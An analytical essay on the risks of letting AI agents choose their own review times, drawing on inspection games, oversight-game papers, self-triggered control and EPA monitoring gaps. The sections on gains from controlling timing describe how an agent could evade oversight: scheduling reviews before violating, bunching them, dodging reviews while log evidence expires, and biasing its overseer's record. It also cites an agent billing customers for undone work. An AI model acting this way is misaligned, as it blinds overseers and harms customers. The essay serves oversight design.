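# The risks of letting an AI system choose when it is next reviewed

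## Reviews, violations and who sets the time

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a payment account to carry out a task in many steps, without waiting for instructions at each one. The people who deploy an agent remain responsible for what it does, but they cannot watch every step of a long task, so they check its work from time to time. They can choose to schedule these checks in advance, make them without warning, or let the agent say when it is ready.

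Long unattended runs are now common. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 working sessions without active human intervention. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that starts an agent five times a day to work on eight software projects. Holloran reads the proposed changes before merging them. Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It made 11% of its stops to get approval before acting. Anthropic adds that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

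Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of customer billing for twelve weeks. The agent issues invoices, answers disputes and maintains the billing software. An engineer will review everything at the end of week 12. Until then, the agent can ask her for a review whenever it judges one useful, or put one off by telling her that a data migration is half finished and next week would be better. The postponement may be sensible, but an agent that had been sending false invoices since week 2 could send her the same message. False invoices are a realistic worry. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a 72-hour test, one agent billed strangers over $12,000 for work it had not done.

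### Terms

The engineer is the overseer, the person or body that reviews the agent and bears the cost of reviewing. A review is any check of the agent's conduct. Older writing about firms, power plants and states uses the terms "inspection" and "audit", but the roles are the same, and "agent" can refer to the inspected party there too. An interim review takes place during the period of work, and the closing review always takes place at its end.

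A violation is conduct that the overseer would stop if she saw it, whether or not it is deliberate. An agent that misreads a tax rule and overcharges every customer has committed one. The mathematics of inspection assumes an opponent who picks the worst moment, but it can also be used for honest mistakes. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out in the standard monograph, *Inspection Games over Time*, that reliability engineers have used the same mathematics for machines. An engineer who wants a guarantee can plan as though a machine will fail at the most damaging time, even though it has no intentions.

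Detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery. If the false invoices begin at the end of week 2 and a review at the end of week 6 finds them, the delay is four weeks. If that review misses them and the next one is the closing review, the delay is ten weeks.

The miss rate, β, is the probability that a review overlooks an existing violation. If one of 100 invoices is false and an overseer checks 50 at random, sampling alone makes β = 1/2. AI systems also make errors in patterns that a review of their outputs does not reliably catch, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Researchers have begun to measure whether monitors can do better. For example, the benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether a monitor can find consequential choices that an agent did not bring to the user's attention during a long run, and can point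 to the evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. So β probably rises as reviews become more frequent, although the inspection models mostly hold it constant.

How useful a late review is depends on how long evidence of a violation lasts. Lasting evidence, such as a false invoice in a ledger, will still be there at the next review, while fading evidence will be gone. If the billing agent opens customer files it should not read, and the access log keeps entries for only seven days, a review three weeks later will find no record of it. Poor timing only delays the overseer's discovery of a violation when the evidence is lasting, but she may never discover one whose evidence fades.

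### Three timing rules

Under agent-chosen timing, the agent decides when its next review takes place. The overseer may set a cap, which is the longest interval between reviews that the agent can choose. The billing agent has a cap of twelve weeks, since the closing review is the only one whose timing it doesn't control. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a cooperative version, in which the agent decides at each step whether to act or ask, and the human decides whether to trust or oversee.

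Under fixed timing, the overseer sets the review times in advance and the agent knows them. Real systems often combine fixed timing with letting the agent choose. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which an application's specification can require a review before certain actions, and further requests for review can arise while the agent is running.

Under random timing, the overseer picks review times at random and keeps them secret. The hazard rate measures the chance per unit of time that a review happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the overseer rolls a die every Monday and reviews on a six, the hazard rate is one in six per week, however long the agent has gone without a review. With a fixed date, the hazard rate is zero until that date arrives.

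### The basic inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an overseer with limited resources and an agent that may gain from a violation. In the simplest version, timing plays no part. The agent complies or violates, the overseer reviews or does not, and neither knows the other's choice when making their own. In this example, payoffs are in arbitrary units. A review lowers the overseer's payoff by 1. An undetected violation raises the agent's payoff by 4 and lowers the overseer's by 10. A detected violation lowers the agent's payoff by 6. It also lowers the overseer's by 3, including the 1 for the review, because some harm has been done and must be repaired.

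| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer reviews | overseer −1, agent 0 | overseer −3, agent −6 |
| Overseer does not review | overseer 0, agent 0 | overseer −10, agent +4 |

If the overseer always reviews, the agent does best to comply, and the overseer spends resources on reviews that never find anything. If she therefore stops reviewing, the agent does best to violate, and then she does best to review again. In every cell of the table, one of them gains by switching. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls this a circular preference structure, and it rules out an equilibrium in which both sides make a predictable choice.

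The only remaining equilibrium is mixed: each side chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other side's two options equally good on average. If *p* is the probability of a review, compliance gives the agent 0 and a violation gives it −6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average. These are equal when *p* = 0.4. If *q* is the probability of a violation, a review gives the overseer −1(1 − *q*) − 3*q* on average and no review gives her −10*q*. These are equal when *q* = 1/8. So the overseer reviews 40% of the time, the agent violates one time in eight, and the overseer loses 1.25 on average.

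In equilibrium, the overseer's probability of reviewing depends only on the agent's payoffs, and the agent's probability of violating depends only on the overseer's. Raising the agent's loss on detection from 6 to 16 therefore leaves the violation rate at one in eight and lowers the review rate from 40% to 20%. Halving the payoff the overseer gives up for each review cuts the violation rate to one in sixteen.

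Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced time into the theory. Negotiators were discussing a nuclear test ban under which an inspector could examine only some of the suspicious seismic events. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, explains that the inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens, so the game models violations whose evidence is gone by the next period.

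The smallest case has two weeks and one review. The agent gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 from a detected one, and notices when a review takes place. Let *p* now be the chance that the overseer uses her review in week 1. If the agent violates in week 1, it can expect (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. If it waits, it can expect *p*, because with probability *p* the review has already been used and it can violate in week 2 for a gain of 1, and otherwise the review is still to come and it complies. The two plans are equally good at *p* = 1/3, so the overseer should save the review for week 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent can then expect only 1/3. If she always reviewed in the same week, the agent could get 1.

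### What the overseer gains by committing

In the game without a clock, the overseer can do better than the mixed equilibrium by announcing her review probability first. Suppose she announces 41% and the agent believes her. A violation then has an expected payoff of −0.1 for the agent, so it complies. She reviews 41% of the time and suffers no violations, so her expected loss is 0.41, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. She reviews about as often as before, and the whole gain comes from the agent's response to a policy it can count on.

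Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, applied this idea from the theory of pricing, where a firm can profit from naming its price first, to inspections. An inspector can publish a policy, but a party that has promised to comply cannot openly threaten to break its word. The overseer announces the probability of a review but keeps the outcome of each draw secret.

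The announcement works only if it binds the overseer. Once the agent complies, each review looks like a waste, and an overseer who decides case by case will be tempted to skip it. Von Stengel has the inspector hand the decision to a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose probabilities the other side can verify. For an AI agent, a scheduling program that the overseer doesn't control day to day could do this. The announcement also helps only if the two sides share some interest. Here both prefer compliance to a detected violation. Avenhaus and Krieger note that when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, announcing a mixed strategy changes nothing, because each side could already guarantee itself the same result.

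Arms control remained the main use of inspection games for decades. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the work from the test ban studies of the 1960s to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which brought measurement error into the models, and then to the chemical weapons and conventional forces agreements.

### A twelve-week deployment and the deterrence condition

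A simplified version of the billing agent's deployment makes a convenient standard case. It lasts twelve weeks and ends with a closing review that finds any violation. The overseer has the budget for one or two interim reviews. Evidence lasts, β is zero, and the agent may begin one violation at any time, which then continues until a review finds it. Avenhaus and Krieger's models use the same setup, usually over a calendar year, and assume that the number of interim inspections depends on the budget.

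Whether a violation pays in this setting depends on how long it lasts. Let it earn the agent *d* per unit of time, let detection cost the agent *b*, and let compliance be worth 0. A violation with detection delay Δ then brings the agent *d*Δ − *b*. On average that is a loss, and the agent does better to comply, whenever

expected detection delay < *b*/*d*.

If the twelve-week deployment is scaled to a length of one, *d* is the gain from a violation that lasts the full twelve weeks, and *b*/*d* is a fraction of the deployment. The expected delay in the formula is the longest the agent can get by choosing when to start the violation.

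If a violation earns the agent 10 a week over a twelve-week period and the agent loses 50 if detected, then *d* is 120, *b*/*d* is 5/12, and the overseer deters the agent by keeping the expected delay before detection below five weeks. With only the closing review, the agent would start on the first day, run for twelve weeks, and gain 70 after the penalty. The overseer therefore needs interim reviews, and how much a given number of them shortens the delay depends on the timing rule. Missed violations lengthen the delay. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's models, with a single interim inspection at the end of one of the first three quarters of a year, the expected delay rises from 11/6 quarters when β, the probability of a miss, is zero to four quarters when β is one.

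The condition assumes that the agent's gain grows at a constant rate over time. Some violations do all their damage at once, and for those the overseer needs to know whether she will find them before a deadline, which requires a different family of models. The values of *b* and *d* are also hard to estimate. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that such estimates are rough even for states and plant operators, and it is even less clear what an AI agent loses by being detected. The overseer can often do without these estimates. In many of the models, the inspection plan that minimizes the expected delay against an agent that is certain to violate is also an equilibrium plan against one that can be deterred, so she can use it without knowing which kind she faces.

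## The case for letting the agent choose

Neither fixed nor random review times depend on what the agent is doing. The engineer who oversees the billing agent might set a review for the end of week 6 or pick the date at random, and either way she would probably arrive during routine invoicing. The agent has information she lacks. It can tell that tomorrow's refunds will be its first in a new currency, that two clauses of a customer's contract contradict each other, or that its next command will delete the old ledger. If it asks for a review at those moments, she can focus on the risky work.

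The gain can be large when risky steps are rare. Suppose the billing agent takes 1,000 steps in its twelve weeks, ten of them are risky, and the engineer has time to look closely at 20. If she picks 20 at random, she can expect to see 0.2 of the risky ones. If the agent recognises all ten and asks about each, she sees them all and has half her time left. If it recognises and asks about only seven, she still sees 35 times as many as she could expect to see by picking at random.

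An agent can also request a review before it does any harm. A fixed or random review usually finds a violation that has already begun, so the overseer can at best achieve a short detection delay. A short delay helps with false invoices, which do more damage the longer they continue, but it hardly helps with a deleted ledger. If the agent requests a review before deleting the ledger, the overseer can refuse to allow it.

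### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati turn this idea into a formal model. They are mainly concerned with overseers who trust an agent too readily or who face more decisions than they can check, and less with agents that deliberately work against them. The game repeats the same four moves:

1. A pretrained AI system, which the game leaves unchanged, proposes an action.
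2. The agent either acts on the proposal (the paper calls this "play") or asks. At the same moment, without seeing that choice, the overseer decides whether to trust or to oversee.
3. If the agent asks and the overseer has chosen to oversee, she can let the proposal stand, substitute another action or shut the system down. In the other three cases the proposal goes ahead.
4. Each side receives a payoff, the action changes the situation, and the next round begins.

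If the agent acts without asking, the overseer's decision to oversee has no effect. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent agents so autonomous that forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, and to isolate what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily. The billing engineer has more power, since she can open the ledger whenever she likes. In the game, safety depends entirely on the agent's willingness to ask, and an agent with other aims could exploit that dependence.

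The main theorem is about an agent that starts acting on its own in a situation where it used to ask. Under two assumptions, if this change does not leave the agent worse off, it does not leave the overseer worse off either.

The first is that the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single function Φ, the potential, tracks the incentives of both sides. Whenever one side changes its policy and the other does not, the expected total payoff of the side that changed moves by exactly as much as Φ. Each side's payoff *V* then splits into Φ and a remainder *U* that its own policy cannot affect:

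*V*(agent) = Φ + *U*(agent), where *U*(agent) depends only on the overseer's policy

*V*(overseer) = Φ + *U*(overseer), where *U*(overseer) depends only on the agent's policy

The second assumption is that *U*(overseer) does not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption, which means the overseer gets no separate benefit from being asked. It could fail for an engineer who learns how the billing system works from the agent's questions.

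In the proof, the overseer's policy stays the same when the agent switches, so *U*(agent) also stays the same and the agent's gain equals the change in Φ. If that gain is zero or more, Φ does not fall. The overseer's payoff changes by the sum of the changes in Φ and *U*(overseer). Neither change is negative, so the overseer's payoff does not fall.

A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the agent and the overseer the same payoff. The shared payoff in *The Oversight Game* deducts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one each time the agent asks or the overseer chooses to oversee. Sharing a payoff makes both remainders zero and the theorem almost self-evident, because anything that raises one side's payoff raises the other's by the same amount. Most of the difficulty lies in building an agent that really has this payoff and listing the unsafe actions for every situation.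 Overman and Bayati present their assumptions as a specification for designers to meet.

They also work out what happens if the designer doesn't quite give the agent and the overseer the same payoffs. Suppose each side's payoff per round differs from a shared payoff by at most κ. A switch that benefits the agent can then lower the overseer's total discounted payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight both sides give to the next round's payoff relative to the current one's. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 400κ, so the guarantee still allows a small difference in aims to cause a large loss over a long task.

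A second theorem shows that if the payoff is shared and at least one pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, then some pair does so with the smallest possible burden of asking and overseeing, and neither side can safely reduce that burden by changing only its own policy. So within the model, an overseer can have complete safety without looking at everything.

Overman and Bayati tested whether the agent and the overseer would find such policies by learning separately. In their first experiment, a simulated agent walked to a goal on a small grid. They trained it without hazards, then put lava at three places on its usual route and let it choose between acting and asking. The simulated overseer did not know the goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rate of asking fell from about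 50% to 28.2%.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants work with simulated tools such as email, smart locks and payment services. Scenarios averaged two or three points where the user's instruction left something important open. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on an exchange but does not say how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Two language models with 30 billion parameters each learned in parallel, one as the agent and one as the overseer, with no human overseer involved. After training, the agent asked at an average of 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer model chose to oversee at 99.8% and 2.7%. Language models can evidently learn to ask selectively, at least when someone has marked the risky points in advance and attached penalties to them.

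### When the overseer cannot see what the agent sees

The main reason to let an agent choose is that it knows things the overseer does not, but in *The Oversight Game* both sides have the same information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each side private information. Only the agent knows whether its proposal is harmful, and only the overseer knows how much she minds each possible outcome. The two still share a payoff, and the overseer still cannot override an agent that does not ask.

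In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will probably fall, but the operator cannot read the sensors. Going ahead is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and she puts the chance of damage at 30%. She therefore expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from letting the robot proceed and 0 from stopping it. She would stop it only if she put the chance of damage above 430/1,270, or about 34%. If she treats requests as routine, a request leaves her estimate at 30%, and she lets the robot proceed. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects her to ignore the request goes ahead without asking.

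The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the chance of damage from 30% to 100%, and she stops the robot. The robot does not know whether its operator would mind the accident, and Tong puts the chance that she would at 50%. Asking about a damaged bracket is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. Averaged over sound and damaged brackets, the shared understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal.

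The 12% condition does not depend on the operator's initial estimate of the danger, so a rare hazard is as much worth asking about as a common one. But if she ignores what a request implies, she will let the robot proceed when the hazard is rare. Tong identifies a region of avoidable harm, where the agent knows of a danger and stopping would help, but the agent does not ask because the overseer would not act on the request. In the example, this region covers every case where the robot's chance of having a concerned operator is above 12% and her own estimate of damage is no higher than 34%.

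Over repeated rounds, this problem can be solved in two ways. The operator can learn from accidents. Nine in ten fast grasps from a damaged rack end with a dropped item or a toppled stack, which never happens with a sound rack, so she can tell from the first accident that the rack is damaged, but only after the harm is done. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore the request this time, so that she takes the next one seriously. Tong shows that this is better than never asking if the chance of a concerned operator exceeds the 12% threshold divided by γ. Dividing by γ raises the threshold slightly because the benefit arrives a round late.

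Letting an agent choose when it is reviewed depends on its requests being a useful sign that something needs attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how an overseer who is asked about everything learns to approve by reflex. A well-meaning agent then has less reason to ask when it has found something serious.

### What an agent gains by reporting itself

An agent that has committed a violation may prefer not to report it. Law enforcement has the same problem with people and firms, and usually responds by treating those who report themselves more leniently. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that an authority can offer this leniency without encouraging violations.

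Suppose an authority examines 20% of 1,000 people at random and fines violators 50. Anyone who commits a violation expects to lose 10 on average, and 300 people decide the violation is worth that. Now the authority offers a fine of 10, or slightly less, to anyone who reports their own violation. A violation still costs about 10, so the same 300 people commit one, but they now report it. The authority has to examine only 20% of the remaining 700, or 140 people instead of 200. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay 10 for certain instead of facing a one-in-five chance of paying 50.

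This works only if the authority keeps examining people who have not reported. If it stopped, the expected fine for silence would drop to zero and nobody would pay 10 to confess. Kaplow and Shavell add that the advantage varies with the method of enforcement and disappears under some methods.

They model a single act, and a continuing violation is harder to deal with. Suppose the billing agent's violation earns it 10 a week and it loses 50 on detection. After two weeks of false invoices, with no review due before week 12, the agent would gain another 100 by staying silent and then lose 50, so even a full pardon would not persuade it to report. If reviews it did not request cut the expected remaining delay to three weeks, it would gain 30 by staying silent and then lose 50, so it would do better to report for any penalty below 20. Leniency can thus bring a violation to light early, but only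 where such reviews already keep the expected delay below five weeks, the same limit that deters the violation in the first place.

### Controllers that time their own measurements

In both oversight games, the agent decides at each step whether to ask now. An agent could also book its next review in advance, much as some controllers schedule their own measurements. A controller keeps a physical system, such as the liquid level in a tank, near a target by taking measurements and making adjustments. It usually measures at a fixed interval, which must be short enough for the worst moments, so the rest of the time it measures more often than necessary. In self-triggered control, the controller uses each measurement to compute when to take the next one (Hertneck and Allgöwer, 2021, *Dynamic self-triggered control for nonlinear systems based on hybrid Lyapunov functions*).

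*Data-driven Self-triggered Control via Trajectory Prediction* (2022) describes a controller that chooses when to take its next measurement. At each measurement, it predicts the worst path the system could take, given a known limit on the noise. It then schedules the next measurement for the first moment when the system might have moved too far from its last measured state. In a simulation of a simple system with two variables and 200 possible measurement times, the controller needed 14 measurements, 93% fewer than if it had measured every time.

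The controller cannot schedule a measurement beyond the end of its prediction, so the length of the prediction limits the gap between measurements. In another example from the same paper, a system of four tanks, the longest permitted gap was ten time steps. The controller therefore needed at least 20 or so measurements over 200 steps, and it took 37. *Robust Self-Triggered Control Approaches Optimizing Sensors Utilization with Asynchronous Measurements* (Tariverdi, 2025) lets the controller choose which sensor to read as well as when, and reports 59–74% less sensor use than with fixed intervals, also in simulations.

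The saving depends on how well the controller can predict. On one standard test problem, Hertneck and Allgöwer's method needed 89 measurements in five seconds, where an older self-triggered method had needed 1,448, and it controlled the system about as well. *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018) explains that a self-triggered controller must estimate cautiously how long it can safely wait. It therefore measures more often than an event-triggered controller, which reacts as soon as the system crosses a threshold but has to monitor it constantly.

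An overseer who cannot watch an agent constantly has good reason to want self-triggered review, in which the agent chooses when it is next checked. The engineering results show that a party that times its own checks can skip most of them and still keep a system stable. But the proofs require a limit on how far the system can drift between measurements. Engineers derive that limit from equations or recorded data, and nobody has a comparable one for the mistakes of an AI agent that handles customer billing.

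### How often deployed agents ask

The evidence is less precise for agents in ordinary use than for the trained models in *The Oversight Game*. Anthropic's coding agent pauses most on complex tasks, where it stops itself more often than people interrupt it. Its pauses therefore seem to depend on difficulty, and an overseer who relied only on her own interruptions would lose many of them. However, few of its pauses were requests for approval before acting, the kind that can prevent harm.

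To measure how well the agent's requests match the need for review, researchers would have to know the share of risky steps at which it asks for review and the share of its requests that concern risky steps. They can't get either number from a count of stops alone. Someone would also have to go through the steps where the agent did not stop and judge which of them needed a review.

Even an agent that asks at nearly all risky steps and few safe ones can make many needless requests, because safe steps are so much more common. Suppose the billing agent matched the trained models and asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. With ten risky steps in 1,000, it would make about 49 requests, of which ten would concern a real risk. The engineer has time for only 20. If she had to judge by the request alone, as the warehouse operator does, she would not intervene, because the chance of harm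 would be about one in five and she would need it to be 34%. An agent that asked at 1% of safe steps would make about 20 requests, half of them justified.

### Errors the agent does not recognise

The first objection to agent-chosen timing is that an agent cannot ask about errors it does not know it is making. A billing agent that misread a tax rule on its first day will overcharge every customer and notice nothing unusual. If it alone decides when reviews take place, the error may well last until the closing review, a detection delay of twelve weeks. A fixed review at the end of week 6 would have halved that delay. The agent's requests may even draw attention away from the worst errors, because it can already take care over the difficulties it notices but will carry on with errors it has missed.

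Neither oversight game answers this objection. Tong assumes that the agent knows whether its proposal is harmful. Overman and Bayati marked the risky points in their ToolEmu scenarios and trained the agent to recognise such points.

Defenders of agent-chosen timing can reply that the agent only has to recognise conditions in which it might be wrong without noticing, not the error itself. A self-triggered controller similarly cannot observe how far a system has drifted between measurements, so it schedules the next measurement by how far the system could have drifted. The billing agent could track how many invoices it has sent since its last review, how much money they involved and how many rules it has applied for the first time, and request a review when any of these passes a limit. The review would then cover the misread tax rule soon after its first use, however confident the agent was.

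A related reply is that an agent can learn its weak points from past failures, even if the part that makes the errors never recognises them. The lava experiment in *The Oversight Game* supports this. The system that proposed the moves never learned about the lava and kept proposing to walk into it. A separate layer chose between acting and asking, and it learned from the penalties where those proposals went wrong. But this layer needed thousands of rounds of practice, with violations along the way, and the lava never moved.

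Both replies cover errors that resemble earlier ones or that arise in conditions someone thought to list, but not errors in work that everyone considers routine. To find those, the overseer needs some reviews that the agent did not request, and a cap on the interval between reviews would guarantee her a minimum number. In these reviews she can also sample the steps at which the agent did not ask for review, to estimate how much it overlooks. Small samples give only modest reassurance. If she checks 50 such steps at random and finds no errors, an error rate of up to about 6% is still plausible by the usual 95% standard. She would have to check about 300, again finding no errors, to bring that down to 1%.

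## The case against letting the agent choose

An agent may leave its errors unreviewed for weeks by accident, because it overlooks them, or on purpose, because its aims differ from the overseer's. The billing engineer usually cannot tell from a request or a postponement which kind of agent she has, so before she hands over the timing she needs to know how much an agent with different aims could gain from controlling it.

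### The detection delay when the agent picks the dates

Suppose the engineer can do only one interim review in the standard twelve-week deployment and lets the agent choose the date. The agent chooses the first morning, before it has sent any invoices, and she finds nothing wrong. It then starts sending false invoices, and nobody examines the ledger again until the end of week 12. If she can do two interim reviews, the agent chooses the first morning for both. The detection delay is twelve weeks either way. By setting the dates herself, the engineer could have cut it to six weeks with one interim review and four with two.

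To deter the agent, the engineer must keep the expected delay below *b*/*d*. Here the delay is the whole deployment, so *b*/*d* would have to exceed 1, meaning the agent would have to lose more from detection than it could earn from twelve weeks of false invoices. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, rule that case out for nuclear plants, because an operator facing such a loss would never start cheating. In that case the closing review alone would deter the agent. If *b*/*d* is below 1, interim reviews at times the agent chooses don't deter it, so they add no deterrence in either case. With the earlier figures of 10 a week and a loss of 50, the agent nets 70, the same as it would with no interim reviews.

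More thorough reviews would not help her either, because a lower miss rate makes no difference on the first morning, when there is no violation to find.

Two requests on the first morning might make the engineer suspicious, but the agent has less conspicuous options. It could request reviews at the end of weeks 1 and 3, each with a plausible reason, and still have nine weeks left, for a net gain of 40. Any plan that puts the last interim review before the end of week 7 leaves more than five weeks, which is enough for a violation to produce a net gain. The agent could also start violating on the first day and postpone its reviews until the end of week 11, which would give it eleven weeks before the first one.

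Letting the agent choose is riskier when evidence expires between reviews. If the agent schedules its interim review for the first morning, it can then read customer files without permission until the end of week 11 and stop. The access log keeps entries for only seven days, so by the closing review it will contain no record of those reads.

A cap limits the damage because the agent can't arrange a delay longer than the cap. With one interim review and a cap of eight weeks, the agent can hold the review at the end of week 4 and violate for the remaining eight weeks. To deter it in the example, the engineer would need a cap of just under five weeks, which requires at least two interim reviews. With two interim reviews, a cap of exactly four weeks would leave the agent no choice, because it would have to hold them at the end of weeks 4 and 8.

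### Four gains from controlling the timing

An agent that controls the timing can gain in four ways, and a rule that removes one of them may leave the others.

It can lengthen the interval between reviews. For a violation that pays by the week, each extra week adds 10 to the agent's gain.

An agent that chooses when it is reviewed can bunch its reviews together. Two reviews on the same morning cover the same work, so the engineer learns almost nothing from the second. A rule that requires a certain number of reviews but no minimum gap between them allows this. A cap on the number of reviews makes bunching harder, because an agent that uses up its reviews together has none left when the next one is due.

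The agent can schedule reviews for times when there is nothing to see. In the twelve-week example, this only means asking for a review before the violation starts. Choosing the timing becomes more valuable to the agent when a violation comes and goes and leaves fading evidence, because the agent can then schedule reviews between episodes. Even a short cap on the time between reviews gives little protection in that case, since an agent that must accept a review every week can still choose the day.

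An agent that chooses its review date also knows when the review is coming, so it can put its work in order first, as people do before an audit. The engineer then sees an unusually tidy week. The same can happen when the overseer sets the date and announces it, because the agent only needs to know the date to prepare.

### What the overseer learns from the reviews

An agent that chooses when it is reviewed also affects what its overseer learns. Suppose a fault in the billing system is present 20% of the time, and the engineer always notices it if it is present during a review. If she reviews at random moments, she finds the fault in about 20% of her reviews and can estimate from her record how common it is. If the agent always chooses moments when the fault is absent, she never finds it, and her record makes the system look faultless.

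A perfect record can mislead her. Suppose she starts out thinking the system is equally likely to have this intermittent fault or no fault. If the fault exists, ten reviews at random times would all come out clean with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so ten clean results would lower her estimate that it exists from 50% to about 10%. But if the agent chooses the times and can always find a clean moment, all ten reviews will come out clean whether or not the fault exists, and her estimate should stay at 50%. An engineer who treats the agent's chosen moments as a random sample will be far too confident that the system has no fault, and may decide to review it less often.

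The bias can also run the other way, because a conscientious agent that asks for reviews when it is struggling will make its work look worse than it usually is. In both cases, the engineer should keep the results of requested reviews separate and estimate the overall fault rate only from reviews whose timing the agent did not influence.

Air pollution monitoring in the United States is a real example. States run the monitors that show whether they meet federal air standards, and a state that fails a standard must impose expensive controls on local industry. Each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its required data in a quarter. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ignores the missing days, which amounts to assuming they were like the others. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution, so it knows which days are likely to have high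 pollution.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether air monitors stopped recording on days with pollution alerts. They began with a monitor on a firehouse roof in Jersey City that had recorded nothing for 13 days around a notorious traffic jam in 2013. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. Over seven years the city issued 21 pollution alerts, and on alert days the share of data the monitor captured fell by 28 percentage points from an average of 88%. They then examined 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. For each monitor, they compared the drop on real alert days with the drops on randomly chosen dates, to avoid mistaking ordinary breakdowns for a pattern. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to be suspicious if its county was already failing a pollution standard.

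Mu and colleagues estimated fine-particle pollution on missing days using readings from nearby monitors. By their estimate, pollution at the suspicious monitors was above the level of the annual standard on 23% of the missing days they could fill in. The estimate is rough, since nearby monitors could supply values for only 38.6% of missing days across the whole dataset, but it contradicts the assumption that missing days were like the rest.

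The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used measurements from outside the EPA's network and also found worse air on days when monitoring sites were off. Fine-particle pollution was about 4% higher on the off days of sites meant to run daily, and about 9% higher at sites that run every third day on a published schedule. Counting the difference would have moved 18% of the sites with worse air on their off days from meeting the standard to failing it. The Office of Inspector General recommended regular screening against such outside measurements, and the EPA agreed.

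The evaluation did not establish malicious behaviour at any particular site. Officials who discussed the earlier findings with Mu and colleagues suggested that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers doubted this, since any such maintenance had made the monitors miss the peaks. But if a monitor is off on the dirtiest days, its record understates pollution by the same amount whatever the reason.

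### How training can produce the same timing without intent

An AI agent could learn to time its reviews badly without planning to hide anything. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement, which makes behaviour that scores well more frequent. Rewarding an agent for interrupting people less can therefore teach it to delay reviews, and rewarding it for passing reviews can teach it to schedule them when it is likely to do well.

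*The Oversight Game* shows how a small penalty for asking can have this effect. In its lava experiment, each request reduced the shared payoff by 0.1 and each unsafe move reduced it by 50. When the overseer was already watching, a request was worth making if it lowered the chance of an unsafe move by more than 0.2 percentage points. This rule is sensible for hazards the designers have listed. But for a violation they forgot to list, only the 0.1 penalty for asking applies, so training discourages the agent from asking about it.

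Related research studies agents that cannot always see their own reward. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent moves through a row of cells towards a goal and can press a button to turn monitoring on. Monitoring lets it see the reward for its task but carries a penalty. The best policy is to go straight to the goal and leave monitoring off, since the agent earns the reward even if it is not shown. The agent has nothing to hide and avoids monitoring only because of the penalty.

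When monitoring is off, the overseer also loses the chance to correct the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who rewards an agent and then leaves the room. The task is the same, and the supervisor would give the same rewards if present, but the agent no longer receives them. If the billing agent learns from its reviews and also chooses when they happen, its choices determine which work the engineer can correct. Bad habits that appear only between reviews persist because she never sees them.

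Flattering timing could spread even if nobody rewarded it directly. In a toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on an action's quality and ignored a second trait. That trait became more common during training when it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. It could not spread if no action had it to begin with. The paper tracks these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, using reward in place of reproductive success. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is the covariance between the trait and reward, divided by average reward.

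Suppose developers train the billing agent on simulated deployments and score each one by what a reviewer finds. At first, the agent requests half its reviews in the middle of a task, with discrepancies still open, and scores 6 on average. It requests the other half just after reconciling its accounts, and scores 8 on average. The overall average is 7, and the covariance between asking after reconciliation and the score is 0.5, so one round of training raises the share of reviews requested after reconciliation by 0.5/7, from 50% to about 57%. If the scores stay the same, the share reaches about 95% after ten rounds. This can happen even though timing isn't part of the scoring rule, and the agent need not represent the reviewer as someone to avoid.

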